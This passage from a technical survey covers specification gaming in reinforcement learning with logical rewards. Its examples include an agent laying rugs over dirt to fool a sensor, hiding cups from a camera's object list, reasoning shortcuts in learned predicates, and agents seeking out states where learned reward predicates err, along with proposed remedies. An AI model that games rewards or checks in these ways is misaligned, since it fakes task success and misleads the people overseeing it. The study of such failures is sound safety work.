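Another experiment used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal. The score depended on how close the output was to 25 kHz and how stable it was over 2 milliseconds. Some circuits scored well by acting as radio receivers and amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory. The designers wanted the circuit itself to produce the signal, just as the StarCraft designers wanted their own agents to win. A formula can include a predicate such as produced_by, but a test for it has to distinguish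 between different causes of the same result.

| Case | What the designers wanted | What the reward measured | Would a relational formula have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing boat | The boat finishes the race | Points | Yes |
| Regenerating shields | Every enemy is defeated | Damage | Yes |
| Flipped brick | The hand holds the brick | Height of one point on the brick | Only with a better test for "holding" |
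| Simulated hand | The hand holds the ball | How the scene looked from one angle | Only with a better test for "holding" |
| Minecraft item | The agent crafts the item | The item appears in the inventory | Only with a test based on crafting events |
| NetHack Oracle | The agent is near the Oracle | A nearby character looks like the Oracle | No, the goal was already a relation |
| StarCraft handover | The trained agents win | The battle is won | No, unless it tested who won |
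| Radio receiver | The circuit generates the signal | The output over 2 milliseconds | No, unless it tested the source |

In the two cases with a clear yes, the reward gave points for something other than the goal. Any reward for the outcome alone would have helped in both, and the boat's would not have needed a quantifier. In the other six, the choice of test mattered more than the form of the sentence. These proportions are weak evidence of how common each kind is, because Dharna and colleagues collected anecdotes that had surprised researchers. No formula protects the computer that evaluates it, because every specification exists in some physical form that an agent in the real world might be able to change, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

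### Rugs over dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) deliberately made a test differ from its intended meaning. A measure hidden from the agent records how well the agent does what the designer wanted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, also uses such a measure.

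A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells. Four contain dirt and one contains a bin. The robot can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and empty it into the bin, or it can lay a rug over the dirt. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts clean-looking cells, including those with rugs. The bin's cell never counts, so the reading starts at 20 and can rise to 24. The true reward is 1 for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin.

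The sensor reward is a numerical version of "no cell is dirty". That is a sensible goal, but the formula fails here because its test for "dirty" gives the wrong answer when there is a rug. Osei first compared two hand-coded policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and averaged a reading of 24.0 with a true reward of 0. The other delivered the dirt and averaged a reading of 23.9 with a true reward of 3.6. The sensor reward therefore did not favor the policy that delivered the dirt.

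Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor reward for 500 episodes of 40 steps each, using a single layout. The final policy laid two rugs and delivered nothing. To fix this, Osei added a penalty of 1 for each rug laid over dirt and another of 1 for still carrying dirt at the end of the episode. Osei trained a second agent on the rise in the sensor reading minus twice the total penalty. Both agents also received a small shaping reward for moving towards the next dirt or the bin.

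| | Sensor reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| True reward | 0 | 2 |
| Rugs laid | 2 | 0 |
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Demonstration episodes | None | 20 |

Besides having the penalties, the second agent trained for longer than the first, and half of every batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The demonstrations seem to have been essential, because in an earlier version new experience gradually overwrote them, and the true reward fell back towards the first agent's even though the penalties were still there. Osei reports no agent with the demonstrations and extra training but without the penalties, so the experiment cannot show how much the penalties contributed.

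The paper also proves an identity. If "proxy" means the rise in the sensor reading over an episode, then

proxy = true + cost.

Each unit of dirt adds the same amount to both sides, whatever happens to it:

- Dirt under a rug adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost.
- Dirt in the bin adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward.
- Dirt that the robot is still carrying at the end adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost.
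- Dirt that the robot never touched adds nothing to either side.

Adding up the four units gives the identity. So if the cost were capped at K, the true reward would always be at least the proxy minus K. Osei did not train an agent with such a cap.

The identity holds only if the designer has listed every exploit in advance. Suppose the robot could also sweep dirt through a gap in the wall. The sensor reading would rise by 1 while the true reward and the cost stayed at 0, so both the identity and the guarantee would fail. Osei acknowledges that the proof depends on every unit of dirt having one of the known outcomes.

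The identity also weakens the claim that the second agent learned without the true reward. Rearranged, it gives true = proxy − cost, so anyone who can compute the proxy and the cost can compute the true reward. Apart from shaping and discounting, the training reward adds up to proxy − 2 × cost, which equals true − cost, so the second agent in effect trained on the true reward with an extra penalty. A designer who could detect every rug and every undelivered load would not need the misleading sensor.

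Osei checked the identity on the two final policies and reports 2 = 0 + 2 for the first and 3 = 2 + 1 for the second. Since the second agent laid no rugs, its cost of 1 means it was still carrying dirt at the end, although the paper describes its policy as free of this behaviour. The readings are also inconsistent, because rises of 2 and 3 from a starting value of 20 would end at 22 and 23, but the paper gives 23 for both.

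### Which way a test should err

No hand-written test is perfect, but a formula shows which mistakes an agent can use. The kitchen formula is

∀x (cup(x) → ∃y (shelf(y) ∧ on(x,y))).

Each object the labelling function marks as a cup adds a requirement, so failing to mark a cup can only make the formula easier to satisfy. Each object it marks as a shelf, and each pair it marks as "on", adds a way to meet a requirement, so marking either one falsely can also only make the formula easier to satisfy.

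| Predicate | Mistake that helps the robot | Mistake that makes its task harder |
|---|---|---|
| cup | Overlooking a cup | Taking a vase for a cup |
| shelf | Taking a cardboard box for a shelf | Overlooking a shelf |
| on | Accepting a cup that leans against the shelf | Rejecting a cup that stands on it |

The designer should therefore make the test for "cup" generous and the tests for "shelf" and "on" strict. This is an advantage of a logical reward over a single score for tidiness, which gives no such guidance about its parts. However, a strict test for "on" rejects some cups that are properly shelved, which makes the reward rarer, and a generous test for "cup" may lead the robot to shelve vases. The guidance also doesn't apply to a two-way formula such as "an object is on a shelf if and only if it is a cup", because making any of these tests too strict or too generous could help the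 robot earn reward it doesn't deserve.

The common convention of treating unreported atoms as false only partly follows this advice. If the camera fails to detect that a cup is on the shelf, the robot loses its reward and so has a reason to make the cup easier to see. But if the camera fails to recognize an object as a cup, the robot has one fewer cup to put away.

### Shortening the object list

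The predicates are evaluated only on objects in the object list. An agent can keep a cup off the list by hiding it behind the toaster, where the camera cannot detect it. It can also put one cup inside another, so that the detector merges them into a single object, or carry a cup into the hall, outside the area where cups are counted. In each case a "for all" formula covers fewer cups, and if none are left it is vacuously true.

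A formula that requires objects to exist creates the opposite incentive, to add entries to the list. Suppose the owner wants at least two clean cups, and the program gives an object a new identifier whenever it enters another camera's view but also keeps the old one. The robot can wash one cup and carry it from one camera to the next, and the list will then contain two clean cups.

Agents in simulations have learned to remove objects without being directly rewarded for it. Dharna and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek in which the seekers used ramps to climb over walls. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The hiders were rewarded for staying hidden, and a formula such as "no seeker sees a hider" would have rewarded the same trick. If they had also been rewarded for making "every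 ramp in the play area is locked" true, pushing all the ramps out would have satisfied that formula too.

The rugs in Osei's gridworld can count as a fault in either the predicate or the object list, depending on what the objects are. If the objects are cells, a rug makes the predicate "dirty" false of a cell that is still dirty. If they are pieces of dirt, a rug removes a piece from the list. A formula that refers to the dirt present at the start, such as "everything that was dirt this morning is in the bin", would prevent both of the robot's exploits, provided that the bin can identify what is put in it.

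An agent can influence the object list even more easily when the list contains only what the agent has seen. The program that learns the first-order reward machines of Ardon and colleagues is given no objects or predicates in advance and takes both from records of the agent's runs. If the agent has never reached a third yellow checkpoint, the program has no atom for it, and "all yellow checkpoints" means the two that the agent has visited. During learning, the environment can expose this mistake by giving no reward at the end of a run that the machine counts as a success. A hand-written reward with the same kind of list would have no such check. Under that reward, a robot in a house with five cups in the kitchen and ten elsewhere would have only five to put away if it never left the kitchen, so it would gain by exploring less.

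One remedy is to take the list from a source that the agent cannot influence, such as an inventory that the owner makes in the morning. The program can then treat a missing cup as not on a shelf. This removes the benefit of hiding cups, but the robot also loses its reward whenever the camera fails to detect a cup in its proper place. A program that distinguished "not on a shelf" from "not currently visible" could handle this better, but it would have to record which cups' locations are unknown.

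### Acting on uncertain labels

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) studies agents that follow a reward machine without knowing for certain which atoms are true. During training, a program computed the agents' rewards correctly from the true labels. To choose actions, however, the agents had to estimate the machine's current state with an imperfect model.

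In the paper's simplest example, a mining robot must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which looks similar but is worthless. The robot has only a probability for each cell. The paper compares three ways to use these probabilities.

The naive method treats the most likely answer as a fact. It assigns a 0.6 probability of gold to one cell that actually contains pyrite, so after digging there the robot counts the gold as found and goes straight to the depot. Nothing later corrects the error, because the method does not keep the probability.

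Independent updating keeps a probability but treats every observation as new evidence. If the robot digs in a cell with a 0.3 probability of gold, its estimate that it has found gold is 0.3. If it digs there again, the estimate rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after ten digs it is 0.97. But the cell either contains gold or does not, and further digging reveals nothing. The robot learned to dig repeatedly in the same place.

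The third method, temporal dependency modelling, uses a model to estimate the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings of the same cell add no new evidence. In the mining example, this was built in by updating the estimate only the first time the robot dug in a cell. The robot then dug in several different cells, which does improve its chances.

Two larger environments showed the same weaknesses. In one, a car must fetch a package and return home without running a red light, but its only camera faces forward, so it cannot detect the light's colour when it reverses through the junction. In the other, a robot must make sure three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3 at the start, but the robot has to enter the kitchen to find out.

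| Environment | Naive | Independent updating | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | Digs up pyrite and leaves | Digs repeatedly in one place | Digs in several places |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Does the chores |

The naive car reverses because the light is red less than half the time, so its best guess is always that it has broken no rule. The kitchen robot with independent updating counts each step outside the kitchen as another one-in-three chance that a chore is done. After ten steps, its estimate for each chore is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.98, so it has no reason to go in. The naive method does well in the kitchen only because its best guess is that each chore still needs doing, so the robot goes in to look.

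Independent updating can still give wrong results when the probabilities for individual atoms are better. Li and colleagues prove this with an example in which an atom is either true throughout an episode or false throughout, with equal probability. The machine moves to a new state if the atom is true and never moves back. After an uninformative first observation, the correct probability that the machine has moved is 0.5. If the next observation shows that the atom was false all along, the correct probability becomes 0, but independent updating cannot go below 0.5 because it cannot revise the earlier step.

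In all four environments, including one in which a robot car has to touch a pillar of a given colour, the method that uses the whole history learned about as fast as an agent with the true labels and ended up performing about as well. Agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. However, the method needs a separate model for each reward machine, and in the environments other than the gold mine, the researchers trained these models on 2,000 episodes with correct labels. In real tasks, some transitions may be too rare for a model to learn.

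The rewards in training were correct, so these agents misjudged their progress but did not gain reward from false labels. A reward computed from the same estimates would be easier to game. With independent updating, a robot could dig ten times in the cell with a 0.3 probability of gold and collect 97% of the reward, even though it probably had no gold. Using the whole history would keep the estimate at 0.3 and remove this exploit, but only if the model stayed accurate in the situations the agent sought out.

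In the environment with coloured pillars, all three methods learned an effective policy, but only the method that uses the whole history estimated the machine's state accurately on test runs with random actions. Li and colleagues suspect that the other agents could compensate for their poor estimates through their movements. The labels are least certain at the distance where a pillar begins to count as touched, and an agent can reduce that uncertainty by moving closer. An agent trained with correct rewards has a reason to avoid ambiguous states, but if the uncertain labels also determine the reward, it may be easiest to collect in those states. Li and colleagues leave training without correct rewards to future work.

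## Predicates learned from data

A hand-written test for on(cup1, shelf1) needs measurements such as the height of the cup's base. Such a test is much harder to write for a camera image, so programmers often train a neural network to do it instead. The network takes the part of the image that contains two objects and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The labelling function then marks on(x,y) as true if the number exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. The meaning of "on" therefore depends on the training data, and a network can fit those data perfectly with a meaning that nobody intended.

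### Three ways to train a predicate

The most direct way to learn a predicate is from labeled examples. People mark images as "on" or "not on", and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. This determines what "on" means in situations like the examples, but not in situations they leave out, such as a cup leaning against a shelf.

A second way is to use a vision-language model, which has already learned from large collections of images and text and so can answer "Is the cup on the shelf?" without any examples from this kitchen. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) note in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that earlier work used such models directly as rewards, typically without exploiting how a task breaks down into parts, and that they tend to fail on complex or unfamiliar tasks. A logical reward could instead ask the model about one atom at a time and use the formula to combine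 the answers, but it would still depend on how the model interprets "on".

The third way needs no labels for the predicates. Suppose the owner only reports each evening whether the kitchen is tidy. Training can then adjust the networks for "cup", "shelf" and "on" until the formula's output matches the owner's reports. Systems that combine neural networks with logical rules often learn this way, because labelling every predicate in every image takes a lot of work.

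*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a self-driving car that must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network gives one image a probability of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". If the two are independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the correct action is to stop, the training error is small, but it is equally small if the image contains a pedestrian and no red light.

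### Two predicates that swap meanings

A network could therefore learn to output "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights, and the rule would still give the correct action every time.

| In the image | Intended predicates | Swapped predicates | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
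| Both | Both | Both | Stop |

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases in which a model gives the right answers using predicates with unintended meanings. For example, a model that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" still gives the right answer when the rule is to stop for either. The swap does no harm until someone uses the predicates in another rule. Suppose an ambulance may ignore red lights in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is on the road. With the swapped predicates, the ambulance treats a lone pedestrian as a red light and drives on.

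The same can happen with a reward. If the owner's verdicts follow the rule "every cup and every glass is on a shelf", the robot cannot learn from them which objects are cups and which are glasses. If the owner later reuses the predicates in "every glass is in the cabinet", the robot can earn its reward by putting the cups there.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a way to count these shortcuts. Let g be the true situation, such as "pedestrian only", and let β(g) be the answer that the rules give for it. A learned meaning is a map α from each true situation to the situation that the predicates report. The map fits the training data perfectly if

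β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data.

One such map is the intended meaning, and the others are shortcuts. In the driving example, "neither" must map to "neither", because only that situation allows the car to go. Each of the other three situations can map to any of the three that mean "stop", which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps. The same formula shows how much different remedies would help.

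| What training requires | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 27 | 26 |
| Correct actions, and different situations must stay distinguishable | 6 | 5 |
| Correct actions, including in emergencies, when only pedestrians matter | 4 | 3 |
| Both of these additions | 2 | 1 |
| Correct actions, and each predicate depends only on its own feature | 1 | 0 |

The emergency rule determines the meaning of "pedestrian", but "red light" can still be wrong whenever a pedestrian is present. The setup in the last row removes every shortcut, but it is hard to achieve with a camera because the network for "red light" receives the whole image, including any pedestrians.

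These counts are for training data that contain all four situations, so more images of the same kind would not reduce them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If exchanging two predicates leaves every rule true, the rules cannot distinguish the two.

### How well the remedies work

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that determine how many shortcuts exist: the rules, the range of situations in the data, the training objective and the design of the network. They test remedies on three systems. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of each answer under the rules, Semantic Loss adds a penalty for outputs that break them, and Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic.

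In one test, the networks received three bits and had to determine whether the number of ones was odd. In another, they had to add two handwritten digits. The training data covered every combination. Among models that had learned the task almost perfectly, all the models in the bit test and between 83% and 100% in the digit test had still learned a shortcut. When the researchers made each predicate depend only on its own bit or digit, none learned one.

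That remedy was not enough when some combinations were missing. In the next test, the systems learned to add digits from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The network can then get sums right while confusing even digits with odd ones. For example, reading 4 and 8 as 5 and 7 still gives 12. Another test used only three pairs of images but asked for sums, products or both. The table gives the F1 score for recognizing the digits, where 100 is perfect.

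| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd pairs, no further remedy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With reconstruction of the image | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| With a penalty for using some digits too rarely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| With digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| With all three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |
| Three pairs, sums only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Three pairs, products only | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
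| Three pairs, sums and products | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

In the first row, the scores for the sums were between 85 and 99, so a user who checked only the answers would have noticed little or nothing wrong. Reconstruction requires the network to keep enough information to redraw its input, which prevents it from merging two digits into one but not from swapping them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports the same problem with three bits, where the learned predicates could reproduce the input but had the wrong meanings.

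The most reliable remedy in these tests was to add a second task that used the same predicates differently. For a household robot, this would mean training "cup" and "glass" on several formulas that treat them differently. Someone has to find such formulas and collect verdicts for each.

The results were weaker on real driving scenes, with 21 predicates and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for the actions but only 39.4 for the predicates. Adding labels for the predicates raised the predicate score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of these labels were poor, particularly those needed for turning left, and the predicates remained wrong in those cases.

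### Learning symbols from the agent's rewards

*Visual Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that collects its own training data, whereas the tests above used data fixed in advance. The agent moves around a grid and must pick up a gem and a pickaxe, in either order, then reach a door without touching lava. It knows the reward machine for this task, but it sees only an image of the grid and is not told which picture is the gem. A neural network estimates which symbol applies at each step, and training adjusts this network until the reward machine predicts the rewards that the environment gave.

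The researchers first trained the network on a fixed set of 40 episodes, half of them successful. It predicted the rewards with top accuracy but could not tell the gem from the pickaxe. Suppose the agent picks up the pickaxe, then the gem, and walks to the door. If the network swaps the two names, the machine moves through "has gem" instead of "has pickaxe". Both states are equally far from the end and give the same reward, so the predicted rewards are still correct.

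In a second experiment, the agent learned a policy while the network was retrained every 40 episodes on the latest data. The network predicted rewards well from early on, but took about 800 of the 1,000 episodes to reach its best accuracy on the symbols, partly because only a successful episode can reveal what "door" means, and the agent rarely succeeded at first. For most of the training, reward accuracy alone would not have shown that some symbols were still wrong.

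The agent could not gain reward from these mistakes because its rewards came from the environment, and the learned symbols only helped it track its progress. If a designer later replaced the environment's rewards with the learned machine, the agent would be rewarded for a false "door" as well as the real one. With the names of the gem and the pickaxe swapped, a new task of fetching only the gem would reward the agent for fetching the pickaxe.

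### "Left of" in three Atari games

GRAIL, the system whose returns and goals in Atari games differed so much, also learns predicates while an agent acts. Shindo and colleagues designed it to avoid writing a separate test for each game, because even the meaning of "left of" varies from game to game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform. In Seaquest, the player can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, "left of the flags" means left of the midpoint between two flags, and the player has to judge this before reaching them.

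Each predicate is a small neural network that receives the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects. It feeds into fixed rules such as "go right if left of a ladder and on the same level". A language model also writes a short program for each predicate from a description of the game. For "left of ladder" in Kangaroo, the program tests whether the player is to the left and at most 8 units higher or lower. During training, GRAIL compares the network with this program at 49 × 49 points and adds the average disagreement, L_CA, to the usual training loss:

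L = L_policy + (1 − γ_CA · t/T) · c · L_CA.

Here t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps, and c sets the strength of the comparison. With γ_CA = 1, the comparison's influence fades to zero by the end of training, so the program guides learning early on and the game's rewards increasingly determine the final meaning.

The first stage of training used simplified games without enemies, in which only the main goals earned rewards. The table gives average returns, with separate figures for programs written by GPT-4o and Claude. In Skiing, scores closer to zero are better.

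| Source of the predicates | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 3,683 | 983 | Not reported |
| Reward alone | 1,280 | 953 | −5,086 |
| Language model's program, unchanged | 1,112 and 910 | 783 and 559 | −5,171 and −5,388 |
| GRAIL | 3,540 and 3,625 | 874 and 981 | −5,253 and −5,021 |

Shindo and colleagues write that training predicates on reward alone often makes them poor or uninterpretable. The returns clearly support the claim that they are poor only in Kangaroo. In the other two games, training on reward alone earned higher returns than GRAIL with GPT-4o's programs. Good returns don't show that the predicates are interpretable, since reasoning shortcuts can produce good returns from predicates with the wrong meanings.

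Their warning that nothing prevents the agent from swapping "left" and "right" also seems too strong for these rules. A swap in Kangaroo would make the agent walk away from every ladder and lose reward, so the fixed link between "left of" and the action of going right gives the predicate some of its meaning. The errors they found were subtler. "Left of ladder" was sometimes true of a ladder on a different platform. "On ladder" was sometimes biased towards the top platform, even for ladders lower down, probably because reaching the top brings so much reward. These errors typically appeared when the comparison with the language model's program had too little weight.

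In Kangaroo, the agents reached more goals as their predicates moved further from the programs. The predicates had to change somewhat because the programs did not fit the game's layout. L_CA measures only how far the predicates moved, so it cannot show whether a change was a useful correction or a distortion of the predicate's meaning caused by reward.

In the second stage, the researchers froze the predicates and trained a new neural part of the policy in the full games. These games again included enemies and smaller rewards, with 20 points for completing a level and 1 point for any other scoring event. The table shows how often agents reached the main goal per episode.

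| Agent | Kangaroo, simplified | Kangaroo, full | Seaquest, simplified | Seaquest, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network without rules | 0.58 | 0.65 | 10.49 | 0.00 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 2.00 | 0.66 | 20.76 | 1.05 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 2.00 | 0.79 | 23.56 | 0.87 |

The full games are harder, so some decline was likely, but GRAIL with Claude still earned the highest return of any agent in Kangaroo, 8,155. The frozen predicates meant the same in both stages, so a change in their meaning cannot explain the decline. Predicates with a stable meaning do not keep an agent pursuing its goal if the reward function rewards something else.

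GRAIL uses predicates only in its policy, so this is only indirect evidence about logical rewards. A policy predicate that is wrong about ladders tends to lose the agent points, because the game's score doesn't depend on the predicate. If the same predicate determined the reward, the error could increase the agent's reward instead. The bias of "on ladder" towards the top platform is a warning, because it suggests that reward can shift a predicate's meaning towards whatever earns a high reward.

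### Rewards computed from learned predicates

Ground-Compose-Reinforce is a more direct test, because its agents train on rewards computed from learned predicates. Li and colleagues first train a labelling function on recordings with correct labels at every step, then freeze it. For each new task, a person supplies a reward machine, and the agent runs it on the learned labels to calculate its own reward. The researchers use the true labels for these tasks only to measure how well the agent actually did.

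One environment is a grid with coloured shapes, in which the researchers recorded 5,000 episodes of random actions. The other is a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. The researchers operated the arm by hand to make 350 recordings, and never deliberately handled more than one box in a recording. The recordings also included accidents and irrelevant actions, such as dropping a box or throwing one off the table. The labelling function learned to judge whether 11 statements about the scene were true, such as "a drawer is open" or "the red box is lifted".

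The agents did well when scored by the true labels. On the grid, they completed three tasks in 94% to 100% of episodes and scored highly on a fourth, repetitive one. The arm learned to pick up all three boxes in order and did so every time, though no recording had shown this. On the task of holding the red box, it earned an average return of 1,538, compared with 736 in the best recording. It found and lifted the green box 61% of the time.

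For comparison, the researchers trained a single network on the same recordings to predict the reward for each whole task. With the robot arm, agents trained on its predictions earned high predicted returns but almost no return under the true labels, which Li and colleagues call reward hacking. On the grid, the same kind of network failed differently, by predicting rewards near zero almost everywhere.

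The separate predicates may have worked better for at least two reasons. Every step of every recording is an example for all 11 predicates, while successes at whole tasks were rare or absent. The reward machine also limits how far errors can distort the reward, since it gives a fixed reward for each transition, whereas the single network could output any number. The two methods differed in other ways, including how they kept track of the past, so the experiment cannot show which reason mattered most.

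The conditions were also favourable, since a hand-written function in the simulator provided perfect labels and the robot's observations were lists of positions, not images. The statements had no quantifiers, and Li and colleagues leave objects and relations to future work. They note that a reward machine is unambiguous only once its propositions have settled meanings, so reward hacking through the propositions remains a concern.

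A second learned component could mislead these agents. The method learns from the recordings to estimate how close the robot arm is to making each statement true or false, and uses these estimates for reward shaping. Without this shaping, the arm learned none of its tasks. But the researchers left the discount factor out of the shaping formula because that worked better in practice. As a result, the extra rewards do not cancel exactly, so a wrong estimate of progress could change which policy is best.

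### Errors that an agent seeks out

A learned predicate can be accurate on test images and still fail as a reward. Let e(s) be 1 if the predicate is wrong in state s and 0 otherwise, and let d(s) be the share of the test data that comes from that state. The measured error rate is ε = Σ d(s)e(s). The agent chooses where to go, so it spends a different share of its time, d_π(s), in each state. If no state is more than k times as common for the agent as in the test data, then

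Σ d_π(s)e(s) ≤ kε.

Suppose a learned predicate is wrong on one test image in a thousand, and the agent encounters any given state at most k times as often as it occurs in the test data. If k is 10, the predicate is wrong at most 1% of the time while the agent is acting. If k is 1,000, this bound allows it to be wrong all the time. The test error rate places no limit on errors in states that never occur in the test data. Training on the reward makes high values of k likely because it leads the agent to states where the predicate returns true, correctly or not.

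If a sensor falsely reports "on" in 1% of readings, independently each time, a robot that waits for 100 readings has a 63% chance of at least one false report. Requiring three positive readings in a row would reduce the chance of a false result to one in a million for any given three. This wouldn't filter out the errors of a fixed neural network, because the network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. If it wrongly accepts an image of a cup leaning against the shelf, it will accept that image three times in a row.

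### Freezing, ensembles and new labels

If a network for "on" were trained to raise the reward it computes, it would soon output 1 for every cup. Freezing the predicates prevents this but leaves their existing errors for the agent to find. In the experiments with the robot arm, the network that predicted whole-task rewards also did not learn from the agents' behaviour, and the agents still exploited it.

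An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same predicate. Networks trained on the same images tend to share the same gaps. If no image contained a leaning cup, for example, all the networks in an ensemble of five might wrongly accept one. If each were wrong in 1% of states and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together in only one state in ten billion, but shared gaps make their errors dependent. The overview by Marconato and colleagues lists ensembles among ways to become aware of reasoning shortcuts, separately from ways to prevent them. Two networks with different shortcuts disagree about an image of a lone pedestrian, which shows a person where a label is needed, but two with the same shortcut agree.

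Such disagreements can also help make the test for "cup" generous and the test for "on" strict. For "every cup is on a shelf", the labelling function can count an object as a cup if any network does, and count a cup as on a shelf only if all networks do. To satisfy the specification falsely, the agent then has to find a state in which every network for "on" wrongly classifies a cup as on a shelf, or one in which every network for "cup" fails to detect a cup. None of the experiments with rewards or policies described above tested this.

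People can deal with the problem more directly by labeling states the agent has recently visited, adding them to the training data and retraining the predicate. This lowers k for the states that matter most. After one round, the network may reject leaning cups, but the agent may find another trick, which the next round has to correct. The visual reward machine improved in a similar way as its agent reached new parts of the task, but its training signal was the environment's reward. If the labels had come from the network, each round would have reinforced its mistakes.

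More data from the agent cannot distinguish the gem from the pickaxe while every episode gives the same reward for either order. Telling them apart requires a label for one of them, or a task that treats them differently. The labels must also come from a source that the agent cannot fool. More labels from the single camera angle that misled people about the simulated hand would have repeated the error, whereas a second camera or a contact sensor would have provided different evidence.

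## Reward rules learned from examples

If a designer can recognize a good outcome but can't write a formula that describes it, a program can learn the formula from examples. The owner's evening reports on whether the kitchen is tidy can again serve as the examples, but here the program is given the predicates and searches for a rule that fits all the reports. The usual method is inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns logical rules from labelled examples and background facts.

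### From labelled trains to a rule

A classic ILP exercise is to work out why some trains travel east and others west. Here are four trains with one car each.

| Train | Colour of car | Length | Wall | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | Red | Short | Railing | East |
| train1 | Blue | Short | Full | West |
| train2 | Red | Long | Railing | East |
| train3 | Blue | Long | Full | West |

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describe an ILP task as three sets of statements. The background facts describe the trains, for example has_car(train0, car0) and car_color(car0, red). The positive examples are eastbound(train0) and eastbound(train2), and the negative examples are eastbound(train1) and eastbound(train3). Anything that does not follow from the background facts and the rule counts as false. The program looks for a rule that, together with the background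 facts, implies as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. One solution is

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

The symbol ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables. In words, a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

Someone must first decide which rules the search may consider, because there are infinitely many possible rules. The most common way is to write mode declarations, which list the predicates a rule may contain and what may fill each position. For the trains, these could be has_car(+train, −car) and car_color(+car, #color). A plus sign requires a variable that the rule already contains, a minus sign allows a new variable, and a hash requires a particular value such as "red". Under these declarations, a rule may name a particular colour but not a particular train.

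A top-down search starts with a rule that is too general and adds conditions. "Every train is eastbound" wrongly includes train1 and train3. With the condition "if it has a short car", the rule still includes train1 and now leaves out train2. With "if it has a red car" instead, the rule covers exactly the eastbound trains, train0 and train2. A bottom-up search starts with a full description of one eastbound train, such as "it has a short red car with a railing", and drops conditions until the rule also covers the other eastbound train. Some newer systems translate the whole search into a logic problem and pass it to a general-purpose solver.

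Either search could also have returned the rule "it has a car with a railing", which is just as short and fits all four trains. The two rules give different results only for trains that are not in the table, such as one with a red car and a full wall, so the examples give no way to tell which rule is right.

More examples make such coincidences rarer. Suppose a condition has nothing to do with direction and holds for each train independently with probability p. If half of n trains are eastbound, the condition fits all the labels with probability (p(1 − p))ⁿᐟ², which is at most 1/2ⁿ. Among 1,000 unrelated conditions, an average of up to 250 would fit two trains by chance, and up to about 16 would fit six. With 32 trains, the average is less than one millionth. ILP systems can often learn from very few examples, even a single one, and the choice between rules then depends mostly on the permitted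 language and the preference for short rules.

The calculation assumes that the conditions vary independently, but in a home they may not. If the owner turns off the lights whenever the kitchen is tidy and never otherwise, "the lights are off" fits the reports as well as "every cup is on a shelf", no matter how many evenings the reports cover. Either rule would predict the reports correctly as long as the habit continued. But using the lights rule as a reward causes a problem immediately, because a robot can turn off the lights much faster than it can shelve fifty cups.

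### Learning from an agent's runs

Ardon and colleagues learn their first-order reward machines with ILASP, an ILP system that takes the same three kinds of input. The background facts describe how any reward machine moves from state to state. The permitted rules specify which edges exist and the conditions for following each one. The examples are the agent's runs, each recorded as a list of the atoms observed at every step.

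The number of permitted rules helps explain why the search for a propositional machine timed out on the hardest grid task. A machine with |U| states, |P| propositions and at most k edges between any two states has (|U| − 2)(|U| − 1)k possible edges, each with 2|P| possible conditions. Seven states, 14 propositions and two edges per pair give 60 possible edges and 1,680 possible conditions in total. A machine can combine many of these conditions, and each additional possible condition doubles the number of combinations.

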